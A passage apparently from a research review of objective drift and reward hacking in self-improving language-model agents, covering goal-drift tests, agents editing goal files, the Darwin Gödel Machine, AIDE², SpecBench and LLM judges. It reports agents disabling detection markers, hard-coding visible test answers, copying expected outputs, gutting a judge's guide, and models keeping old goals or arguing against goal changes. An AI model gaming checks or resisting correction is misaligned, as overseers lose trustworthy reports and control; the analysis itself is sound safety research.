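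The maze results suggest that the conflict depends on what the designer controls. Enclosing the hard maze restricted where robots could go and raised novelty search's success rate from 5 of 100 runs to 39 of 40. Rewarding nearness to the exit restricted which robots could reproduce, and the search nearly always failed. Limiting the possible behaviours can evidently help a search, while rewarding progress towards a particular result within those limits can ruin it. POET's designers also limited the space, by allowing only a few kinds of obstacle in its courses. Such limits are harder to set for an agent that works with text and computer code.

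### Filters and how they fail

If a fixed goal is too restrictive and pure novelty too permissive, using a language model to filter for what people would find interesting might keep the search on worthwhile things. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses such a filter to choose among the tasks that an agent is ready to learn. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses language models to write new tasks as code and then check whether each one is interestingly different from earlier tasks. This should deal with the flowers in Pokémon, since a model is unlikely to rate the hundredth arrangement of petals as interesting.

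The search can then exploit the judge. The false comments that misled the labeller in ACES could just as easily make a dull task sound original. Dharna and colleagues describe a related failure in Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to collect varied prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how likely each answer was to be unsafe, but some evolved prompts were so strange that it labelled harmless answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. A judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time was more resistant to this failure.

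A model may also have a narrow idea of which tasks are interesting. If that idea resembles its prior for skills, the model will favour familiar kinds of task and overlook the local, unusual ones that rewriting also tends to lose. This is an inference from the rewriting experiments, which did not test task choice.

A minimal criterion avoids rewarding extremes, because a task gains nothing by exceeding it. But meeting a difficulty standard doesn't make a task useful. Suppose an agent keeps any task at which it succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. Guessing coin tosses would always meet that standard, because the agent can't improve at it.

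The system that sets the tasks can also make them look suitably difficult when they are not. In PAIRED, a level designer learned to create tasks that one agent could do and another could not, since such tasks should be hard but possible. In a robotics version, the designer could change the resistance in a robot's joints during a trial. It seemed to tell the two agents apart, and it applied stronger forces to the one that was supposed to fail. The gap between their scores grew, but it no longer measured anything about the task. The researchers never fully established how the designer recognised the agents.

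Human selection is the most direct filter. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) combined human choices with novelty search in deceptive mazes, and Ecoffet and colleagues cite later work in which human input made such a search more efficient. Their main concern is that a person can't look at every candidate in a long search. They suggest training a model to predict people's preferences, which had already worked for ordinary reinforcement learning.

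Training agents on human comparisons has its own well-known exploit. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two short video clips looked closer to success. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. Adding visual cues for depth solved the problem. People judging a skill library would see even less of what happened if they read only the agent's summary.

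All these filters usually act after the search has tried a behaviour, which is too late if the attempt itself does damage. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple test of whether a search can avoid harmful attempts, in which novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

### A target outside the search

Stepping stones are an argument against pruning a skill library strictly by its current results, since a skill that helps with nothing today might make a harder task possible later. POET's upright walker also suggests trying new skills on old tasks, because an agent that keeps using its first adequate procedure may never discover that it has learned a better one. However, pruning less strictly also lets exploits stay in the library.

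Rewarding an agent for writing new skills is riskier than rewarding the robots for new behavior. Physics and walls limited what the robots could do, but an agent can vary a text file indefinitely. If it is rewarded for difference, its library could fill up with procedures for slightly different file names, much as the robots without walls around them scattered across empty ground.

Measurement is the greater difficulty. Suppose the billing agent starts choosing its own practice tasks. In January most of them concern tax and rounding, by June most concern page layout, and the agent passes 80% in both months. Because the tests differ, the steady score doesn't show whether the invoices are still correct. The search also has no fixed target that the agent could have missed. Objective drift can be defined for such a system only if someone keeps the intended objective outside the search, for example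 as a set of orders with hand-checked invoices that the agent never sees while learning.

In their novelty search experiments, Lehman and Stanley checked whether each robot had reached the exit to know when to stop, but they didn't use the result to choose which robots reproduced. A company could likewise run the hand-checked orders every month and use the result to decide whether to pause the agent or restore an older library. If the agent used the same result to choose which skills to keep, the orders would become another proxy.

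The reference set will still need changes, for instance when the company begins selling abroad. People should make those changes and also run the old library on the new orders. Otherwise, a lower score could mean either that the agent has drifted or that the test has become harder.

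## Language-model agents that set or revise their own goals

A language-model agent can influence its own goals by choosing what to practise, splitting an assigned goal into subgoals, or editing the text that states the goal. An agent can have any one of these abilities without the others. For example, a billing agent instructed to produce correct invoices might choose to practise calculating foreign sales taxes. It might also divide the month's work into importing orders, calculating totals and sending invoices. Or it might rewrite its instructions to ask for "invoices that customers accept", which is a different goal because few customers complain about invoices that undercharge them. Only the rewriting changes the stated goal, but an agent can also drift from it by practising the wrong things or treating a subgoal as the whole job.

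### Choosing the next task

Voyager, Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent, chose its own tasks in pursuit of a goal its designers had fixed. In the prompt, GPT-4's ultimate goal was to "discover as many diverse things as possible" and become the best Minecraft player in the world. After each task, GPT-4 read the agent's inventory, surroundings and record of successes and failures, then proposed one new task meant to be novel, interesting and not too hard. Wang and colleagues liken this to novelty search, but with GPT-4 judging novelty in place of a distance measure. When they replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random curriculum, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item.

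The limits of Voyager's GPT-4 checker also limited the agent's goals. GPT-4 couldn't see the screen, so Voyager's designers instructed it to avoid any task that it couldn't verify from the player's status, including all placing, building, planting and trading. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out a large part of the game for an agent meant to do as many different things as possible. Voyager built a house only when people took over checking its work or setting its tasks. The designers wrote this restriction down, but an agent that picks tasks based on what has passed before could narrow its goals in the same way without leaving a rule for a reviewer to find.

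*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar power to an agent that learns to use SUMO, a road traffic simulator. In each round, a "curriculum agent" reads the list of saved skills, an index of saved knowledge and the record of failed tasks, then looks for a gap and writes a task to fill it. For example, the library already had ways to estimate people's journeys from roadside traffic counters, but they all took the counters' positions as given, so the curriculum agent wrote a task on where to put them. An "action agent" then attempts the task, and a "critic agent" checks whether the results can be reproduced, whether the files support the claims and whether anything failed silently. In about 80 hours, the library grew from 5 skills to 150.

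People fixed the direction here too, by telling the curriculum agent to favour novelty, diversity, practical value, gaps in coverage and rising difficulty. Liu and colleagues chose these criteria partly to stop the agent from collecting approvals on a narrow family of tasks, which they compare to reward hacking. The aim behind the criteria is

$$J(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{Q}}\left[\text{Perf}(q; \mathcal{M})\right],$$

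which is the agent's average performance with saved memory $\mathcal{M}$ on tasks $q$ drawn from $\mathcal{Q}$, the full range of traffic-simulation work. SimSkill doesn't estimate this average while it learns, so it has no direct measure of whether its practice tasks resemble the work people want done. Of the 150 skills, 61 concern signals, junctions, freeways and network operations, while 13 cover impact analysis and validation, which includes safety, the environment and equity. That may be a fair picture of the field. But a city that cared mainly about road deaths might have wanted a different mix, and nothing in the loop would have shown the mismatch. Liu and colleagues say that keeping the tasks in line with the intended range requires careful design and human guidance.

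The researchers tested the saved memory on two held-out sets of 40 tasks, where it raised success by up to 25 percentage points, though it didn't help every model. This is good evidence of competence but weaker evidence about what goals the agent would pursue, because the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and didn't test which tasks the agent would go on to choose.

During development, the system also often skipped the critic and stopped as soon as the action agent reported success, so unchecked work could enter the memory. The control loop consists of plain-language instructions, which a model can misread. Liu and colleagues added reminders and suggest an external check that every required step has produced its output.

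SimSkill once revised how it chose tasks. Its memory contained nothing on bicycle-sharing schemes, and the curriculum agent concluded that SUMO could not simulate them. The action agent tried to support three versions of this claim, and the critic refuted each one. The agent then adopted the principle that a gap in its memory doesn't imply a gap in the simulator. It also relaxed its preference for novelty so that checking and comparing existing methods counted as useful tasks. Both changes seem sensible, but they lasted only until the end of the session because SimSkill saves skills and knowledge, not changes to its own instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest saving such changes in future. An agent that did so would be editing the instructions that set its direction, and bad revisions would persist along with good ones.

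### Keeping a goal under pressure

Almost any long task needs subgoals. AutoGPT, one of the agents that Wang and colleagues compared with Voyager, works mainly by splitting a goal into subgoals and carrying them out in turn. An agent may keep pursuing a subgoal that is no longer useful, or come to treat it as the real goal. Some researchers call this "intrinsification".

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested four models for early signs of goal drift. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The researchers arranged the available shares so that buying for one goal meant neglecting the other. In some runs, the agent also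 received emails from unhappy stakeholders, news of more successful rivals and distracting technical questions. Once it had begun to drift, it received news articles praising the new strategy. None of these messages instructed it to change its goal.

The main measure compares the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a calm baseline run, $\phi_b$, with the share in the test run, $\phi_e$:

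$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2. A second measure covers inaction, where the agent fails to sell shares that no longer suit its goal.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, every model drifted under pressure. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Surprisingly, with the profit goal the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other goal greatly reduced drift in every model. Some of the original drift therefore probably came from how the models interpreted the prompt, since a human manager told to maximise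 profit might also give some weight to an environmental complaint.

Arike and colleagues tested subgoals by telling the agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then minimise emissions. The agents drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through actions in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, and drifted only slightly through inaction. Every model was worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones. A skill-library agent with a new goal might likewise write suitable new skills while leaving the old ones in place.

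To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. This mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense sentences, drift increased with the number of these replies, because the agents tended to continue the pattern. They conclude that agents drift largely by imitating the behaviour already in their context. The evidence is suggestive at best, since most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

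### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, using the more explicit kind of prompt. GPT-4o mini still drifted under pressure over 30 quarters, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift. Unlike the earlier drift score, the paper's score describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero.

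The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. GPT-4o mini ran for 30 quarters, then each newer model continued from its record for another 10. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, usually further. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude, which reason at length before acting, generally recognised the right goal but often didn't readjust the portfolio to match it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models mostly put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones.

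In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without drawing the agent's attention to it. The GPT and Gemini models and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Rewriting the goal text therefore doesn't always change the goal an agent pursues, at least while a record of its earlier behaviour remains in the context.

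Obeying the system prompt over a user's contrary request was only weakly linked to resisting drift. Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt more reliably than the Gemini models did, yet it inherited drift more easily than Gemini's thinking version. Results also depended on the task. When the agents prioritized patients in a hospital emergency department instead of buying shares, most recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. In that task, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, so drift from an assigned goal isn't always a change for the worse.

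Each of these experiments took place within a single context, so none shows lasting objective drift. They also tested models from 2025 or earlier. They are relevant to skill libraries because a library brings past behaviour into new contexts, sometimes from a weaker model that the operator has since replaced. The effect may well be smaller with skills, because a skill contains much less of the original behaviour than a full record does. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, an agent's written notes passed on far less of its tendency to cheat than its conversation did. A useful test would have GPT-4o mini write skills while drifting, then give a newer model only those skills. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders can also deliberately shift an agent's objective by planting text in the pages it reads.

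### Agents that edit their own goal files

There is very little controlled evidence on agents that rewrite the files stating their own goals or identity. Two small experiments from 2026 come closest, and neither used a skill library.

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) put 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a simulated desert where they had to find water to survive. Each agent had two copies of a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, one fixed and one that it could edit. When an agent had stored enough important memories, it saw both copies and decided whether to revise the editable one.

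Most agents never changed their profiles. In one set of three short runs, only 8 of 75 did. The count depended on how often the agents could reflect. Five revised their profiles at the lowest reflection threshold and one at the highest. In a longer set of nine runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Some agents with ruthless profiles added promises to protect others.

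That last change might reflect the model's training to be helpful and harmless, just as rewritten skills move towards what the model would have written anyway. Ng and colleagues can't tell, because they haven't yet run the comparison without assigned personalities. More importantly for objective drift, they counted changes to moral boundaries, not to goals, and did not test whether agents behaved differently after a revision. Another agent, Hale, revised its profile five times without completing a trade, so a self-written goal file can evidently change a good deal while the agent does much the same as before.

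Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, measured behaviour directly, but the experimenter, rather than the agent, edited the agent's self-description file. The original description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, while the edited one called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the edited version, the agent talked repeatedly with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it decided what to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A judge model scored how strongly the agent showed the new style on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.

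| Self-description | Memories kept | Strength of the new style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Yes | 5.4 |

The fraction of the change that survived the restoration was $(5.4-2.0)/(7.0-2.0) = 0.68$. Tallam concludes that an agent's memory can preserve a change after someone has undone it in the visible file. If this holds for skills, restoring the billing agent's original instructions would not be enough to undo the change, because the skills it wrote under the altered instructions would remain.

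However, the experiment doesn't show how much the edited description contributed, because the users had asked for speed and the agent may simply have remembered their wishes. To find out, Tallam would need an agent that met the same users but kept the original description throughout. If its memories also produced a score near 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect of its own. Five tasks and one model are also too few to support a general estimate.

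### Would an agent protect its goal?

In a well-known 2008 argument, Steve Omohundro drew on the economic theory of rational choice to predict that capable agents won't let their goals change. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he held that an efficient goal-directed system would develop certain subgoals whatever its main goal, even if nobody had programmed them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal preservation among these subgoals and explains that an agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it.

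In symbols, let $U$ measure how well things go according to the agent's present goal, and let $V$ be a proposed replacement. The agent has a reason to reject the change whenever

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } V].$$

If the billing agent expects to get 950 of the next 1,000 invoices right with its present goal, but only 700 after switching to "invoices that customers accept", it should refuse the switch. It judges the switch by its present goal, so how well it would meet the new goal doesn't count.

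Philosophers have questioned how far this reasoning goes. In discussing self-preservation, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something useful for one of an agent's goals may not serve the whole set. The same objection applies to goal preservation. A billing agent whose goals are to produce correct invoices and to follow its owner's instructions has a reason to let the owner change the first goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an analysis by Gallow, who finds that randomly chosen desires would not guarantee particular choices but would bias agents towards some, including preserving their own desires.

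The more serious difficulty for a skill-library agent is that the argument assumes the agent recognises a change of goal and decides whether to accept it. An agent whose goal is in an editable file may never face that decision. It might shorten a long file, merge two similar instructions or remove a line that seems out of date, and so change the goal by summary, error or convenience while believing it is tidying up. For example, there is no sign that any model had decided against the user's rule about deleting emails when the summaries left it out. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues more broadly that learning can change what an agent is in effect aligned to, and suggests testing this now instead of waiting for more capable agents.

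An agent that guards its goal may still let it drift if it compares each edit only with the current version. Suppose the agent rejects any edit that loses more than 5% of the current goal, and each edit loses 2%. It will accept thirty such edits in a row, and the final version will preserve only about 55% of the original ($0.98^{30}$). By Omohundro's argument, the agent would then have a reason to defend the altered goal against anyone who tried to restore the original. Comparing each edited version with a fixed original, like the one the agents in MicroVerse had, would prevent this.

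If skill-library agents protect their goals, we would expect them to spot and reject edits that weaken the goal text, perhaps keep backup copies of it, and get better at this as models improve. If their goals change mainly by accident, we would expect the goal text to degrade much like the rest of the file, and the agents to accept a correction as readily as they accepted the error.

An obedient agent would also keep a goal that its users still wanted, so seeing an agent keep its goal isn't enough to show why it does. A better test would include both a change to the goal that the user openly asks for and an accidental loss of the goal that nobody wanted.

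| What guides the agent | The user asks for a new goal | A tidy-up deletes part of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Its present goal | Resists, or later restores the old goal | Restores the missing part |
| Whatever the file now states | Accepts | Carries on without it |
| What its users want | Accepts | Restores the missing part or asks |

Existing results don't fill in this table. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents that ignored a new system prompt in the investment test had failed to notice the change or had chosen to disregard it. The agents could also plausibly have been imitating their own earlier behaviour. The test didn't let them change the prompt back, which would have been much stronger evidence that they were protecting their old goal. Arike and colleagues cite experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values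 without being prompted to. But a model that resists when it recognises a threat to its values could still lose a line from its goal file in a routine summary.

The simplest first step would be to repeat Guo and colleagues' rewriting experiment on a goal file, pairing each line that states the goal with a line about something else that is similar in length and equally unfamiliar to the model. If the goal lines survive no better than the others, the agent isn't specially protecting them. If they survive much better, the change the agent was asked to make would show whether it is protecting its own goal or what its users want.

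## Agents that rewrite their own code and the tests that select them

An agent that edits its skills or its goal file still runs inside a harness that people wrote. Some experimental agents can rewrite the harness too. That gives them much more room to improve, but the code they edit may also produce the records that a test relies on.

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent, since a new tool might help one model and confuse another. Current self-rewriting agents make the change first and then test it, so they rely on a benchmark instead of a proof to establish that the change helps.

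### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one simple coding agent. The agent has a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, however badly it scores.

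An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. This applies the stepping-stone idea from open-ended search. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in performance.

The researchers used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which uses only Python, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The original agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14.0% of the Polyglot tasks. The table gives the best agent's score after 80 rounds for the full system and three reduced versions.

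| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Top scorer always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest agent always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvements were ordinary engineering, such as replacing one passage of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

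Part of the Polyglot gain came from selection. The 38.0% score came from 50 tasks that had also guided the search. On the full benchmark, which includes tasks the search had not used, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original. That gain of 16.5 percentage points is nearly a third smaller than the 24-point gain on the 50 tasks.

The remaining gain carried over to some new settings. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original's Polyglot score, from 14.2% to 28.9%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. But the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 1.3 and 1.2 points on that benchmark with two other models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, which fits the SWE-bench agent's result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet much better than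 the Polyglot agent's results.

### A perfect score from a disabled check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in which the model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result when its context grew long. The model once reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the harness put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A checking program then searched the model's own text for these markers, which meant the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three coding tasks, for using its tools properly and not imitating them.

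One variant scored 1.67 by getting better at detecting and removing imaginary tool calls. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. With no markers to copy, the model could keep producing imaginary tool calls undetected.

The researchers hid the checking program from the agents while the agents rewrote their own code. They report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the program was visible, but give no rates. Hiding the program did not prevent the cheating, because the program checked a log that the agent's own code produced. A log produced by the sandbox, outside the agent's code, would have been much harder to disable.

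This is a specification exploit, similar to the evolved program that deleted its answer files. It is less clearly objective drift, since there is no sign that the agent approached its coding tasks with a new aim. It could still lead to drift, because a perfect score makes a variant more likely to be chosen as a parent, and its descendants would inherit the disabled check. Without that check, the system could not select against invented tool calls.

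The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed mainly to save compute, and they suggest letting agents rewrite them in future. An agent that can rewrite them could favour its own descendants without improving at anything.

### Two loops and two scores

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, uses one score to guide the work and a separate score to select which agent survives. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as two loops.

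In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measurable target, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. It edits the code repeatedly, guided by a visible score, until it has used up a fixed budget. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on data the agent never sees. The agent attempts each task several times, and its grade is its average hidden score over all the tasks.

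In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade is higher than the best so far, and neither agent can change that rule. Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite can't get a higher grade by using more resources.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The original agent always refined its best solution so far. The final one divides its effort among five strategies, and its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history.

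The term *recursive self-improvement* overstates what happened in the main run, because Weco's human-built agent wrote every change to the agent being revised. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, lists AIDE² among systems that improve the improver. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting one of the discovered agents in the outer loop. The discovered agent averaged a grade of 0.780 and the human-built one 0.782, over three runs each, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-modification, since each parent writes its own changes.

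### Less reward hacking in one lineage

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on a kind of task not used for selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network, which gave 38 pairs of kernel and training program. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speed-up.

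| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 21 |
| Accepted at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Accepted at step 85 (final) | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built | 39% | 15 |

The percentages imply that the final agent beat the human-built one by only three pairs, which could easily be luck, and the original by nine. If the pairs were independent, a difference as large as nine in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because pairs that share a kernel aren't independent and each result is already an average of three runs.

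Both evolved agents also come from the same line of descent. Without rates for the two other runs, we can't tell whether hidden-score selection usually reduces reward hacking or happened to do so once. Measuring reward hacking in the final agents from those runs would be an easy next step.

The measure also counts kernels that don't cheat. A kernel overfitted to the isolated test counts the same as one that exploits a flaw in the timing. The fall from 21 pairs to 12 may therefore mean that the later agents wrote more robust kernels but would respond the same way to an obvious chance to cheat.

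Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which rewrites caused the fall. The simplest candidate is a line the final agent adds to every coding prompt, reminding the model that hidden data will determine the score and telling it to prefer robust, general solutions. If this line caused most of the fall, anyone could get most of the benefit by adding it to the original agent by hand. The improvement might also depend on the model believing the warning. To measure the line's effect, researchers could add it to the original agent, remove it from the final one, and repeat the kernel test on both.

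Another new feature was a rule against choosing solutions with suspiciously high scores, but it can't be the cause because it never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it on the agent's other test runs. The new search method is a more plausible cause. One of its five strategies is to seek simple, robust solutions, and spreading effort across strategies gives the agent less reason to keep refining a solution that works only on the visible test. Shorter prompts might also help, since they contain less earlier code for the model to imitate.

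Selection itself is the explanation that matters most for skill libraries. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the three runs rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible score, so a system that selected on visible scores would have accepted them. Some of those wins were probably noise, but this is the most direct evidence that hiding the score changed which rewrites the runs kept.

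The final agent also repaired part of the test. One task's hidden scoring script crashed on all its cases if any single case failed, and the agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the repair would also have raised the agent's grade, so selection would have favoured it anyway. The patch also suggests that the code under test could affect how the hidden scoring ran, and a harmful patch might have used the same access.

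### How far visible tests mislead

AIDE² selected its agents on hidden scores, but most coding agents improve their work against tests they can see. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents can see the tests. Both studies come from Weco, so they are not independent. The coding agents in *SpecBench* write software rather than rewrite themselves, but they face the same kind of selection.

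SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. Each comes with a written specification and visible tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test joins them, groups the results and filters the groups. The reward hacking gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

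where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

The hidden tests distinguished good software from bad, but the visible tests barely did, because nearly all agents passed almost all of them. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for stronger models, but no model closed it entirely. The gap also grew with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of results, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

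The clearest exploit was a fake compiler. A real compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent instead used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it and kept the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

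Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but failed in combination, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap therefore includes a good deal of ordinary incompetence. Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude had written under continuous human supervision. It had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Its development tests contained only valid ones. These tests are a good example of a proxy that omits part of the objective, though it seems odd to call the result reward hacking.

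Adding harder visible tests cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it on the compiler task by 25. Searching for longer didn't reliably close the gap either.

An earlier version of the work reported more striking figures. Across three models, the visible score improved without any real gain in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, a set of kernel tasks, and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of hard problems such as scheduling and packing. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with visible gains and the share with real gains grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

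The 73.8% figure for KernelBench probably overstates the cheating. It counts as cheating any kernel that ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a whole network. If a legitimate kernel halves the time of an operation that takes up 1% of training, training speeds up by only about 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide. The figure also can't be compared with the 55% for AIDE²'s original agent, because the two studies used different rules and models.

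In the same early work, asking agents to review their own progress for signs of reward hacking gave inconsistent results. When agents did this after every improvement in the visible score, the KernelBench rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but the ALE-Bench rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### When the judge is a language model

Many skills produce writing or analysis that no simple program can check, so a language model has to judge it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that rewrote prompts to raise scores, mostly for contract review. Many of those scores came from language-model judges.

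In one test, a skill for analysing contracts scored 100% on 47 cases because the agent had copied the expected answers from saved results of earlier runs. In a clean sandbox without tools, the same skill scored 68.1%, or 32 of 47. Without tools, the agent may also have failed some cases it could have solved without copying, so 68.1% could be slightly too low. The copying is well documented, because one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would output the expected text. Across six sets of cases, agents that could reach the answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

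A faulty test case exposed the cheating by accident. Its expected answer required the agent to report a full stop as a serious contract violation. No honest analysis would do that, so a perfect score proved that something was wrong. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases and calls them canaries. They take little effort to add, but they would not catch an agent that copied every answer except those that looked absurd.

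Other failures occurred without access to the answers. In one, the system replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the harness gave each one a default score of 3 out of 5. Since 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt. In another, the system learned to fill its explanations with terms that the judge rewarded. Its score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it was no better at finding problems in contracts.

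The failure closest to objective drift began when a software error marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a mistake, and the system then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. This lasting change raised the score but removed part of what users wanted the agent to do.

Wahi tried to improve one judge by rewriting its scoring guide. After four rounds of changes, the judge's exact agreement with reference scores had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. More broadly, he uses fixed checks that can override the judge. They limit the size of each edit, confirm that the output format still works and reverse any edit that lowers the pass rate on the training cases. In about 50 rounds, they stopped or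 reversed 13 changes.

This is a report from one practitioner, based mainly on single runs of small test sets. The best evidence that the gains were real comes from a set of 100 cases, where the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and he says that repeating a test could change the result by one case.

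### Gains that fail to transfer

Even a real gain may not carry over to a different task. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied four methods of improving agents to two harnesses and two benchmarks, which gave 16 lineages. The benchmarks tested customer service at a bank and coding. The methods could rewrite the source code of one harness, but in the other, Codex, they could change only the outer parts, such as prompts, skills and settings.

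The researchers ran the original and final agents eight times on every task to measure reliability (the average success rate) and coverage (the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once). Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 lineages, and coverage rose in 10. Reliability also rose in 10 lineages on the tasks that were never used in the search.

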